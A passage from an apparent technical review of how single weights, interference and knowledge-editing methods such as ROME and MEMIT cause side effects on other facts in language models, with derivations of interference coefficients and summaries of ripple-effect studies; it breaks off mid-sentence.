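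At the other extreme, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight, which they called a "super weight", can destroy a model's ability to generate text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing. Apple's *The “Super Weight”* (2025) gives the example of the language model Llama-7B, which produces gibberish after losing one of its roughly seven billion weights.

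Super weights also matter for quantisation, which stores weights or activations with fewer digits and so changes nearly all of them slightly. A super weight produces rare, very large activations. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* reports that even simple rounding is competitive with the best methods if it leaves those activations at high precision. Small errors therefore do little harm except in a few places, where the model is very sensitive to them.

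Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal experiment. Setting the known super weights to zero caused a collapse in all five models for which Yu and colleagues had published the weights' positions. In OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, perplexity rose 3,663-fold. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because the researchers searched for them by size alone, which turned out to be a poor way to find them.

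A super weight is more like a gene whose loss kills the organism than a gene with two unrelated effects. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples. This suggests that a super weight contributes to a general function that every behaviour depends on, which would make its many effects vertical pleiotropy. These experiments do not show that super weights are related to superposition.

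Subramanian and colleagues also trained OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions while letting only its largest weights change. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers, accuracy rose to 64%. In the failed runs, loss on the training questions fell but perplexity on other examples rose sharply, so changes that fitted the training questions had damaged the model's other predictions. This comparison is better evidence about large weights than about super weights in the strict sense, because most of the 8,192 would not have produced the largest spikes on every input.

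### Ablating weights one at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied which inputs each ordinary weight matters for. They removed, or "ablated", one weight in an MLP layer at a time, ran the model over a body of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A large language model then read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short computer program. One weight, for example, mattered when the current token was "import" or "from", two keywords in the programming language Python.

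To test a rule $f$, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except at the tokens the rule picked out. If $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies, then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

A recovery of 1 means the rule accounts for the weight's whole effect. The researchers also calculated the recovery for the opposite rule, restoring the weight only where $f$ does not apply. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75 and its opposite's was at most 0.25. Rules that covered more than half of all tokens did not count. Finally, they rescored each surviving rule on ten samples of text that the language model had not seen, and called a weight robustly interpretable only if its average score reliably passed.

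They tested two dense models and two sparse ones, whose training had forced 98–99% of the weights to zero. The percentages below exclude the zero weights.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass robustly on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design and stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
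| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on varied text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and a training corpus. More than a tenth of the dense models' weights seemed at first to have a simple description, but nearly all of those descriptions fit the original sample only by chance and failed on new text.

In the sparse models, as in the true-or-false network, some weights had much narrower roles than the neurons they fed. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero incoming weights, with separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in the story model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its incoming weights raise its activation on those verbs, but others lower it on "thought" and "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops.

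The results do not show that the other 98–99% of weights in the dense models each serve many behaviours, because a weight can fail the test for other reasons, such as having a single function that the rules cannot express. For example, one weight in the code model makes a closing quotation mark less likely while the text is still inside a quotation. An opening mark and a closing mark can be the same character, so the best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, far below the pass mark of 0.75. Rules that could look back up to eight tokens reached 0.83 for the same weight. Even these rules cannot refer to meaning, such as whether a phrase describes a person, so a weight that tracked meaning would also fail.

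A weight's effect may also be too small to describe. Removing a single weight changed the average loss by amounts ranging from more than a thousandth of a nat to less than a millionth, where the measurement is mostly noise. The dense models had few weights with effects above a ten-thousandth of a nat, and the sample from Pythia-70m had none. Sparse weights still passed more often than dense weights with effects of similar size, but that comparison included few dense weights with large effects. Changing the language model also shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

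A short description does not prove that a weight serves one behaviour, either. The best rule for one weight in Pythia-70m applied to backslashes, curly brackets, full stops, quotation marks and commas. This rule is short, but it covers both prose punctuation and computer code. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules show when a weight matters but not what it does. Without a fixed list of behaviours, such as the 100 outputs that Le Nagard and colleagues used, the rates in the table measure how easily people can describe a weight's uses, and only indirectly how many uses it has.

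### Interference weights

Some of a weight's effects may have no use at all. To separate useful effects from by-products, Olah and colleagues look at the effective connections between features, which they call virtual weights. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, one matrix $W$ both compresses the features and reads them back, so the virtual weights are the entries of $U = W^TW$. For the pentagon,

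$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31\\ 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81\\ -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81\\ -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31\\ 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The network's task is to copy each feature to its own output, which requires only the five 1s on the diagonal. The other 20 entries are interference weights, which exist because five directions cannot all be at right angles in a plane. They raise the loss or leave it unchanged. None of them can be removed on its own, because all 25 entries are computed from the same ten numbers in $W$. Changing the horizontal coordinate of feature 1 alters nine entries, only one of which is required for the task.

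Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a larger toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, whereas the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing copies can therefore help tell the two kinds of weight apart, at least in a toy network. In a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary and to give them low confidence.

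Sharing a weight can also be useful. In another of the note's examples, a network must double two features that it stores as opposite directions along one line. A single weight of 2 doubles both without error. But changing that weight to triple one feature would triple the other too. A shared weight can therefore make an edit difficult even if it caused no error before the edit.

Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a trained language model, the single-layer transformer described earlier. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and possible next tokens. In one example, the training data contained the word ACETYLCHOLINE in capitals, where the token "IN" is followed by "E". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this connection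 has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Other examples depend on features that the researchers extracted with a second network, but this one involves only tokens, so a poor choice of features cannot explain it.

The connection does little harm in practice. For a direct connection of strength $w$ to a possible next token, Turner and colleagues estimate its effect on the model's predictions as

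$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ measures how active the source is and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the target token. Other parts of the network make "utions" very unlikely after "IN", so $p$ is close to zero and even a large $w$ hardly matters. The effect is about a thousand times smaller than those of the most effective connections from "IN". Competition between possible next tokens thus hides interference here, much as the ReLU does in the pentagon.

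Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the smallest estimated effects raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, from about 3.4. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, the total benefit from the helpful ones was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones, and the most effective weights were nearly all helpful. These virtual weights connect tokens to features, and no edit to the model's real parameters can remove just one of them.

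Turner and colleagues also found that a single virtual weight typically improves some predictions and worsens others. A mutation can similarly help one trait and harm another, but superposition is not needed to explain the pattern in the weights. A connection that makes "E" more likely after "IN" improves the prediction when "E" comes next and worsens it when "T" does. Any model that cannot predict the next token with certainty will show this pattern, even if its features are perfectly separate.

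Results for single weights, real or virtual, are also a poor guide to what happens when many weights change together. Suppose a million small changes each move the same output by a millionth of a unit. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the output moves by about a thousandth of a unit, but if they all have the same sign, it moves by a whole unit. Rounding errors are close to the random case, which helps explain why models still work after quantisation. An edit is closer to the same-sign case, because its changes combine to move one answer. Part of that combined movement also occurs on any other input whose activations overlap with those that produce the answer.

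## How does editing one fact disturb others?

An engineer may alter every number in a weight matrix to change one answer. The most widely studied editing methods use a formula to compute the new weights, so researchers can calculate how much the edit will affect other facts. A single edit usually has very little effect on any particular unrelated fact. But once a layer has to handle more distinct inputs than it has neurons, every edit of this kind affects at least one of the others.

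### How ROME changes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". The researchers first looked for the layers that recall the object. They ran the language model GPT-2 XL on a prompt and saved its activations, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which made the correct answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored some of the saved activations, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

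Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the running vector in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model's middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

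ROME then treats the output matrix $W$ of one such layer as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token. The matrix turns it into the value $Wk$, which the layer adds to the running vector. ROME gets the key for the Space Needle by averaging the activations over 50 short random texts that end with the name. To get the value for a new answer, such as "Paris", it searches for an output vector $v$ that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" but hardly changes how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". This search does not change any weights.

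Finally, ROME inserts the new pair:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

Here $\hat W$ is the edited matrix, and $v - Wk$ is the shift the edit must produce. The matrix $C$ equals $KK^{T}$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys the layer already uses. Engineers estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject.

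The change has rank one, so each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector, $C^{-1}k$. Still, in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, editing one fact can alter all of the matrix's roughly 67 million entries.

Many other matrices would return $v$ for the key $k$. ROME's formula gives the one with the smallest total squared change in the outputs for existing keys. The derivation assumes that $W$ is the least-squares fit to the stored pairs, so that $WKK^{T} = VK^{T}$, where the columns of $V$ are the stored values. Requiring $\hat Wk = v$ adds one term, giving $\hat WKK^{T} = VK^{T} + \Lambda k^{T}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update. The factor $C^{-1}$ makes the change smaller along directions that are common among existing keys.

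Single edits worked well in Meng and colleagues' tests. On GPT-2 XL, they made the new answer more probable than the old one in all but a handful of 7,500 cases, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. In a separate test with 10,000 records, accuracy on an unrelated fact was 24.2% both before and after the edit. Meng and colleagues consider that test insensitive because an edit is more likely to damage facts about closely related subjects.

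### The interference coefficient

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what the update does to every other key. If an engineer edits fact $i$, the layer's output for another fact $j$ becomes

$$\hat W k_j = Wk_j + p(i,j)\,(v_i - Wk_i), \qquad p(i,j) = \frac{k_j^{T}C^{-1}k_i}{k_i^{T}C^{-1}k_i}$$

Editing fact $i$ also gives fact $j$ the same shift, multiplied by the interference coefficient $p(i,j)$. If the coefficient is 0, fact $j$ does not change. If it is 1, fact $j$ receives the whole shift, so an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris pushes the subject of fact $j$ towards Paris just as strongly.

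The coefficient is easier to picture after a change of coordinates called whitening, which replaces each key $k$ with $x = C^{-1/2}k$. Whitening stretches and shrinks the space until the keys, taken together, are spread equally in all directions. The coefficient is then an ordinary dot product divided by a squared length:

$$p(i,j) = \frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{|x_i|^2}$$

Suppose the whitened keys of two facts are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so editing either fact shifts the other by 60% as much. When the keys differ in length, the percentage depends on which fact is edited. If the first key were $(2, 0)$, editing the first fact would shift the second by 30% as much, but editing the second would shift the first by 120% as much.

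Keys that look almost identical before whitening may not interfere at all. Take a layer with only two keys, $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.98, because both have a large first coordinate. But

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 200 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the whitened keys are $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, which are at right angles. For an edit to the first key, $C^{-1}k = (0.05, 0.5)$, which gives ten times as much weight to the coordinate that distinguishes the keys as to the one they share. The contributions from the two coordinates add up for the edited key and cancel exactly for the other.

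### Why some interference is unavoidable

That example works because it has as many dimensions as keys. With $m$ keys in $d$ dimensions, whitening ensures that $\sum_j x_jx_j^{T}$ is the identity matrix. It follows that

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(i,j)^2 = \frac{x_i^{T}\big(\sum_j x_jx_j^{T}\big)x_i}{|x_i|^4} = \frac{1}{|x_i|^2} = \frac{1}{k_i^{T}C^{-1}k_i}$$

The squared lengths $|x_i|^2$ add up to $d$, so their average is $d/m$. The average of their reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of their average, so the sum above averages at least $m/d$ over all the keys. The edited fact's effect on itself contributes 1 to that sum, since $p(i,i) = 1$. The effects on other facts contribute the rest, which averages at least $m/d - 1$. Interference can therefore vanish for every key only if $m \le d$.

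A real layer is far past this limit, because every token in every context produces a key. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) notes that the matrix $KK^{T}$ is typically of full rank, so changing the weights in any direction affects the output for some existing key. AlphaEdit, which aims to edit only in unused directions, must instead edit in directions that existing keys use very little.

The same calculation shows that each disturbance is usually small. If $m$ is much larger than $d$, dividing the sum among the other keys gives an average squared coefficient of about $1/d$, so the typical size of $p$ is about $1/\sqrt d$. GPT-J's MLP layers have 16,384 neurons, so the typical size there is about 0.008. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* finds the same dependence on dimension for overlaps between vectors in strong superposition.

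The same geometry that makes a random mutation unlikely to help in Fisher's model also limits how much a targeted edit disturbs any one other fact. The total disturbance still grows with the number of other facts. For a million keys in 16,384 dimensions, the squared disturbances to the other facts add up to about 60 times the square of the intended shift.

### Overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues measured the coefficients in 11 models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama 2, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 128 facts that every model completed correctly and computed $p$ for every ordered pair of facts in each layer. Every layer of every model had nonzero coefficients between different facts. The coefficients averaged about zero, with a sharp peak there and heavy tails, so most pairs barely interfere and a few interfere strongly.

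Whitening by itself would produce much of the peak at 90°, since vectors spread evenly through thousands of dimensions are nearly all close to right angles to one another. Hu and colleagues take the peak as a sign that models tend to store facts in orthogonal directions. In the last layers of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90°, but those between the original keys did not. Other layers may differ. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) compared 200 pairs of subjects in two layers of Qwen2.5-14B and found that the average cosine between the keys of distinct subjects was close to zero. For very similar subjects, such as two iPhone models, it was around 0.5.

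Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a narrow peak and a few extreme values. They take higher kurtosis to mean weaker superposition. Kurtosis tended to rise with size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, but it was lower in the Llama 2 models than in smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models. It was also higher in early layers than in late ones. Hu and colleagues infer that larger models keep facts more separate.

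The $1/\sqrt d$ rule also predicts less interference in wider layers, but kurtosis is a poor measure of interference because it would stay the same if every coefficient were multiplied by ten, and a few pairs can dominate it. In GPT-J's first MLP layer, seven pairs of facts have a coefficient of 1.00 in both directions, and the next highest value is 0.13. If all the other coefficients were around 0.008, those 14 values out of 16,256 would account for 93% of the variance.

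The table shows some of the coefficients that Hu and colleagues report for the first layer of four models. In each row, the coefficient is the share of the shift that reaches the second subject when the engineer edits the first.

| Edited subject → other subject | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky → Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
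| Vladimir Bukovsky → Vladimir Mayakovsky | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 → Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Internet Explorer 5 → Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.07 or less |

Hu and colleagues suggest that pairs with high coefficients are closely related in meaning. For example, they expect that editing this layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. In GPT-J, a simpler explanation for the high coefficients is that the names end alike. Meng and colleagues note that GPT-J runs attention in parallel with the MLP, so its first MLP layer receives each token before attention has added information from earlier tokens. Two subjects with the same last token would then have the same key in that layer, whatever the rest of the name.

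All seven pairs fit this account. Three end in the same word, such as "Afghanistan" and "Kingdom of Afghanistan". The other four share an ending, such as the "1" in the two operating systems. The two versions of Internet Explorer are much closer in meaning but end in different numbers, and their coefficient is close to zero.

These first-layer values are also a poor guide to ordinary edits. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), ROME's default layer in GPT-J is layer 6, and by then several rounds of attention could have added context to the key.

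### How interference adds up over many edits

After $n$ edits, the total shift in the output for an unedited fact $j$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(i,j)\,\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i$$

where $W_{i-1}$ is the matrix just before edit $i$. Since ROME calculates each shift $\delta_i$ from the current weights, a new edit automatically corrects any disturbance that earlier edits have caused to its own fact. Only later edits can disturb it again. The first edits in a series therefore suffer the most interference, and the last suffers none.

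Hu and colleagues state that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends towards infinity. The sum gains one term per edit but, as with many small weight changes, its length grows in proportion to $n$ only if the terms point the same way. It grows as $\sqrt n$ if their directions are independent. The table gives the disturbance to one fact as a multiple of a single edit's shift, assuming that all edits have shifts of equal size and that $p$ is always about 0.008 in size.

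| Number of edits | Independent disturbances | Aligned disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 78 |

Aligned disturbances match the size of a full edit after 128 edits, the square root of 16,384. Independent ones take 16,384 edits.

The measured coefficients average about zero, which is evidence against full alignment, but even a slight bias eventually produces linear growth. Suppose the coefficients average 0.001 and the cosine between the shifts of different edits averages 0.1. If the coefficients and shifts vary independently of each other, the linear part overtakes the random part after about 600 edits. Such biases are plausible. For example, changing many people's native language to French pushes the output in similar directions each time, and the keys for people's names may overlap more than average.

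To test whether disturbances accumulate, Hu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J repeatedly and tracked its confidence in unrelated facts. Confidence fell gradually until the model could no longer produce those facts. This confirms that repeated edits do harm, but it doesn't show that the disturbance grows linearly, because confidence need not fall in proportion to the disturbance.

*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how disturbances from different edits combine. It expands the squared disturbance to an edited fact into a sum over pairs of edits. Each term multiplies the dot product of the two edits' shifts by two key overlaps, which determine how strongly the fact triggers each edit. Interference can therefore shrink if either the keys or the shifts become closer to perpendicular.

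Cao and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT, an extension of ROME. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT to insert many facts at once by spreading each change over several layers. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's key overlaps were much smaller than MEMIT's, but its edits still became less reliable as their number grew. Cao and colleagues inferred that overlap between the shifts also contributed to the decline. Their method, DeltaEdit, keeps a new shift nearly at right angles to earlier ones when accumulated interference is high, and it retained more edits than existing methods. This suggests that the shifts in ordinary sequences of edits are not fully independent.

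Interference is most extreme between two edits to the same subject. ROME's key depends on the subject, not the relation, so edits to a person's birthplace and employer use almost the same key. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025), the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit was to the same subject than when it was to a different one.

### What the linear model leaves out

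The coefficient $p$ predicts how far a layer's output moves, but not whether the model's answer changes. That also depends on the margin by which the correct answer outscores the alternatives and on how later layers process the disturbance. A fact with a wide margin can withstand many small shifts and then fail suddenly. Cao and colleagues observed a similar pattern across whole sets of edits, with success declining slowly as interference accumulated and then dropping sharply past a threshold.

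Attention also affects the answer, because later attention layers have to carry the recalled information from the subject to the end of the prompt. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on excessive attention to the edited subject. The original facts remain in the model, and a sparse mask trained on a small set of edits can restore facts changed by edits outside that set. An edit may therefore hide the old fact more than replace it, and the description of a layer as a store of keys and values may be incomplete.

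The model with fixed keys fits ROME better than it fits MEMIT. ROME changes the output matrix of one layer, which leaves that layer's keys unchanged because earlier weights produce them. MEMIT edits several layers in turn, so a change in one layer can alter the keys in the next. The coefficients for a single layer do not include that effect.

The assumption that all edits are equally large also fails, sometimes by a wide margin. A single ROME edit could leave a model unusable, and *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced this to a mistake in the code. The formula uses the averaged key throughout, but the code used the key from the bare prompt in some places. When the two keys differed greatly, the denominator $k^{T}C^{-1}k$ was far too small, which made the edit far too large.

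Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found the same mismatch and showed when it destroys the model. In GPT-2 XL, the average denominator was 0.04 for destructive edits and 9.60 for ordinary ones. In nearly all the destructive cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was the first token of the prompt, where activations are unusual. The worst edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 69 to about 26,000. Using the averaged key consistently kept the maximum perplexity at 71. This kind of collapse came from a programming error, not from superposition.

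Correcting the code did not remove the slower damage. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J with the corrected method. When they applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model, it kept preferring the correct answer for 80.6% of the related facts they tested. When they applied all the edits to one model in sequence, it did so for 59.5%.

### Is superposition the fundamental reason?

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is "the fundamental reason" why models cannot absorb repeated edits. Liu and colleagues later tested parts of this claim by studying methods that add the keys of earlier edits to the matrix $C$, so that new edits avoid disturbing them. They proved that this reduces the total change to the weights if the edits do not work against each other. In experiments on Llama 3 8B, it also better preserved both the edited facts and the model's general abilities. Protecting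 randomly chosen keys instead changed the weights somewhat less than using no protection, but made the edits less successful. Overlap with the particular facts already edited therefore seems to matter.

Key overlap also helps predict what a model forgets during fine-tuning (further training on new examples). *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that the new answer determines how large the disturbance is, while key overlap determines which stored facts it affects. The study compared four kinds of key, and their ranking by overlap with stored keys before training exactly matched their ranking by how much forgetting they later caused.

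Other studies suggest additional causes. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that the edited matrices in Llama 3 8B grew with every edit, reaching more than ten times their original size under MEMIT. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the damage to interference in the few directions along which a matrix acts most strongly, and reports that protecting those directions also limits the matrices' growth. These explanations are compatible with overlapping keys, but they make it harder to call any one cause fundamental.

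None of this work varied the amount of superposition in a language model while keeping everything else the same. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) explains that such a test is difficult because nobody knows the full set of features in realistic data, so the study uses an artificial task with features fixed in advance. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also links forgetting to superposition, but it says only that the earlier research on editing "suggested" a primary cause.

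The argument also has a gap, because Hu and colleagues measure overlap between keys, whereas superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense is overlap between features. A key normally combines many features. Even in a layer where every feature had its own direction at right angles to all the others, the keys for two Russian poets could overlap, because both would contain the features for "Russian" and "poet". The capacity limit would apply to this layer too, since a limited number of features can combine into far more keys than there are dimensions. Interference between facts would then be unavoidable even without superposition.

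## Do side effects follow meaning or accidental overlap?

Editing one fact in a model can change unrelated facts or fail to update related ones. If an engineer edits the team a model gives for the footballer Lionel Messi to one in a different league, the model's answers about his league should also change, but its answers about his nationality should not. An unwanted change to his nationality would resemble harmful pleiotropy. A failure to update his league suggests the opposite problem, that the facts about his team and league share too little inside the network.

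Both failures depend on which facts change together, which can happen for different reasons. The keys for two Russian poets overlap because the poets have something in common. Two features in the pentagon overlap only because a plane can't hold five mutually perpendicular directions. More dimensions would remove the overlap in the pentagon but not between the poets' keys.

### Ripple effects that fail to happen

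*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test set that covers both failures. Its abstract gives the size as 5,000 edits, but the three subsets add up to 4,000: 2,000 facts recently added to the online database Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, which fall under six criteria. The table illustrates the criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets.

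| Criterion | Example question | Should the answer change? | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Yes | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
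| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes | at least 86.8% | at least 86.8% | at least 86.8% |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Preservation | Who is another sibling of Prince? | No | – | – | – |

MEND is an older method that trains a second network to turn ordinary gradients into more local edits. The aliasing score is the lowest Cohen and colleagues found for any combination of model, method and subset. The table leaves out preservation scores because they rest on fewer than one question per edit.

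Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, so edits that changed nothing else would have scored 100% on relation specificity. ROME preserved only 37.6% of those answers, which concerned facts about the same subject that should have stayed the same. The same edits also failed to update most of the implied facts.

The methods did worse when an edit had more consequences. Popular subjects appear in about 115 Wikidata facts on average, and random ones in about 13. ROME's score for logical generalisation on GPT-J was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones.

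As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On the random subset, this raised Llama-7B's average score from 48.7% with ROME to 82.5%. On the popular subset, its relation-specificity score rose from 20.6% to 78.0%. The model could thus work out many of the consequences when it read the new fact, but it often failed to do so when the fact was in an edited matrix. It seems to have lacked a connection between the edited fact and the implied ones, rather than the ability to reason about them. However, the prompt works only while the engineer keeps supplying it.

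The analogue of vertical pleiotropy is missing here. If the network stores Messi's team and his league separately and does not derive one from the other, editing the team does not change the league.

But separate storage explains only some of the failures. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from each of three models after ROME edits. The model gave its old answer in 20.5–27% of cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant. The share of old answers must be higher among questions whose answers should have changed, since an unchanged answer is a failure only there. Even so, the edit often disturbed the related fact without changing it to the right value.

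### Shared gradients and shared logic

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict which implied facts would follow an edit. For each fact, they calculated the gradient, which lists how much a small change to each weight would raise the probability of the model's original answer. They then compared the gradients $g_x$ and $g_y$ of two facts with a measure called GradSim:

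$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos(g_x, g_y) = \frac{g_x\cdot g_y}{|g_x|\,|g_y|}$$

If an engineer makes answer $x$ more likely by moving the weights a small amount $\eta g_x$, where $g_x$ is the gradient of that answer's probability, the probability of answer $y$ changes by about $\eta\, g_x\cdot g_y$. Answers with similar gradients become more or less likely together, and answers with perpendicular gradients hardly affect each other. ROME and MEMIT do not take steps of this kind, so the calculation only suggests what to expect from them.

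Qin and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 XL and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, mostly with the popular subset of RippleEdits. They measured propagation in three ways: how often the model gave the correct new answer, how much that answer's log-probability rose, and how large this rise was relative to the edited fact's own rise. The correlation between GradSim and propagation was as high as 0.85. The data points fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues take to be successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters.

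For facts that should have stayed the same, they found no significant correlation. Damage could still be related to shared gradients, because they used the signed change in log-probability. If similar gradients made a fact more likely to change, but not always in the same direction, the rises and falls could cancel. A later study by Baser and colleagues, discussed below, ignored the sign and found that GradSim correlated moderately with the size of the disturbance.

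Qin and colleagues also examined three cases in which logic and gradients might conflict. In the example below, the edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian.

| Question after the edit | Relation to the edited fact | Gradient similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is he *not* a citizen of? | Negation | Very high | The model still answers "Syria" |
| What language does he speak? | Implied: Arabic | Higher for "Syria" than for "Arabic" | The model may answer "Syria" |
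| The edited fact, asked in another language | Same fact | Mostly near zero | The edit carries over poorly |

The negated question is the most informative. It means nearly the opposite of the original, but its wording and subject are almost the same, and the probability of "Syria" rose almost in proportion for both. Too much sharing caused this error. The abstract attributes the failures in general to very low similarity, which does not fit the negation measurements but does fit the cross-language test. In that test, which used Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, the two questions had the same meaning but seemed to depend on different weights.

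Shared gradients thus seem to depend more on a question's subject and wording than on what would make its answer true, so they are not purely a matter of chance. A gene's effects similarly depend on where the organism uses its product, not on which effects would be useful together.

### Predicting which other facts will move

In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects well beyond the neighbourhood of the edited fact. They assembled 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from three existing collections. Their measure, CLaRE, is the cosine between two facts' running vectors, taken at the subject's last token about a third of the way through the model. It needs no gradients, so it can compare every pair of facts in the collection.

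They tested CLaRE on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT. For each model they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, one to edit and one to watch. On the watched fact, they measured the change in scores across all possible next tokens and the absolute change in the log-probability of the original answer. CLaRE's rank correlation with these changes ranged from about 0.70 to 0.92, while GradSim's ranged from 0.31 to 0.69 on the same pairs.

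These correlations are high, but they partly reflect how Baser and colleagues chose the pairs. They made sure that the sample covered a wide range of disturbance, as measured in a trial with AlphaEdit. They also report that disturbance is minimal below a similarity of about 0.7 and rises sharply above it. Suppose that similarity made no difference at all below this threshold and predicted the order of disturbances perfectly above it. If a fraction $q$ of the pairs in a large sample lay above the threshold, the rank correlation would be

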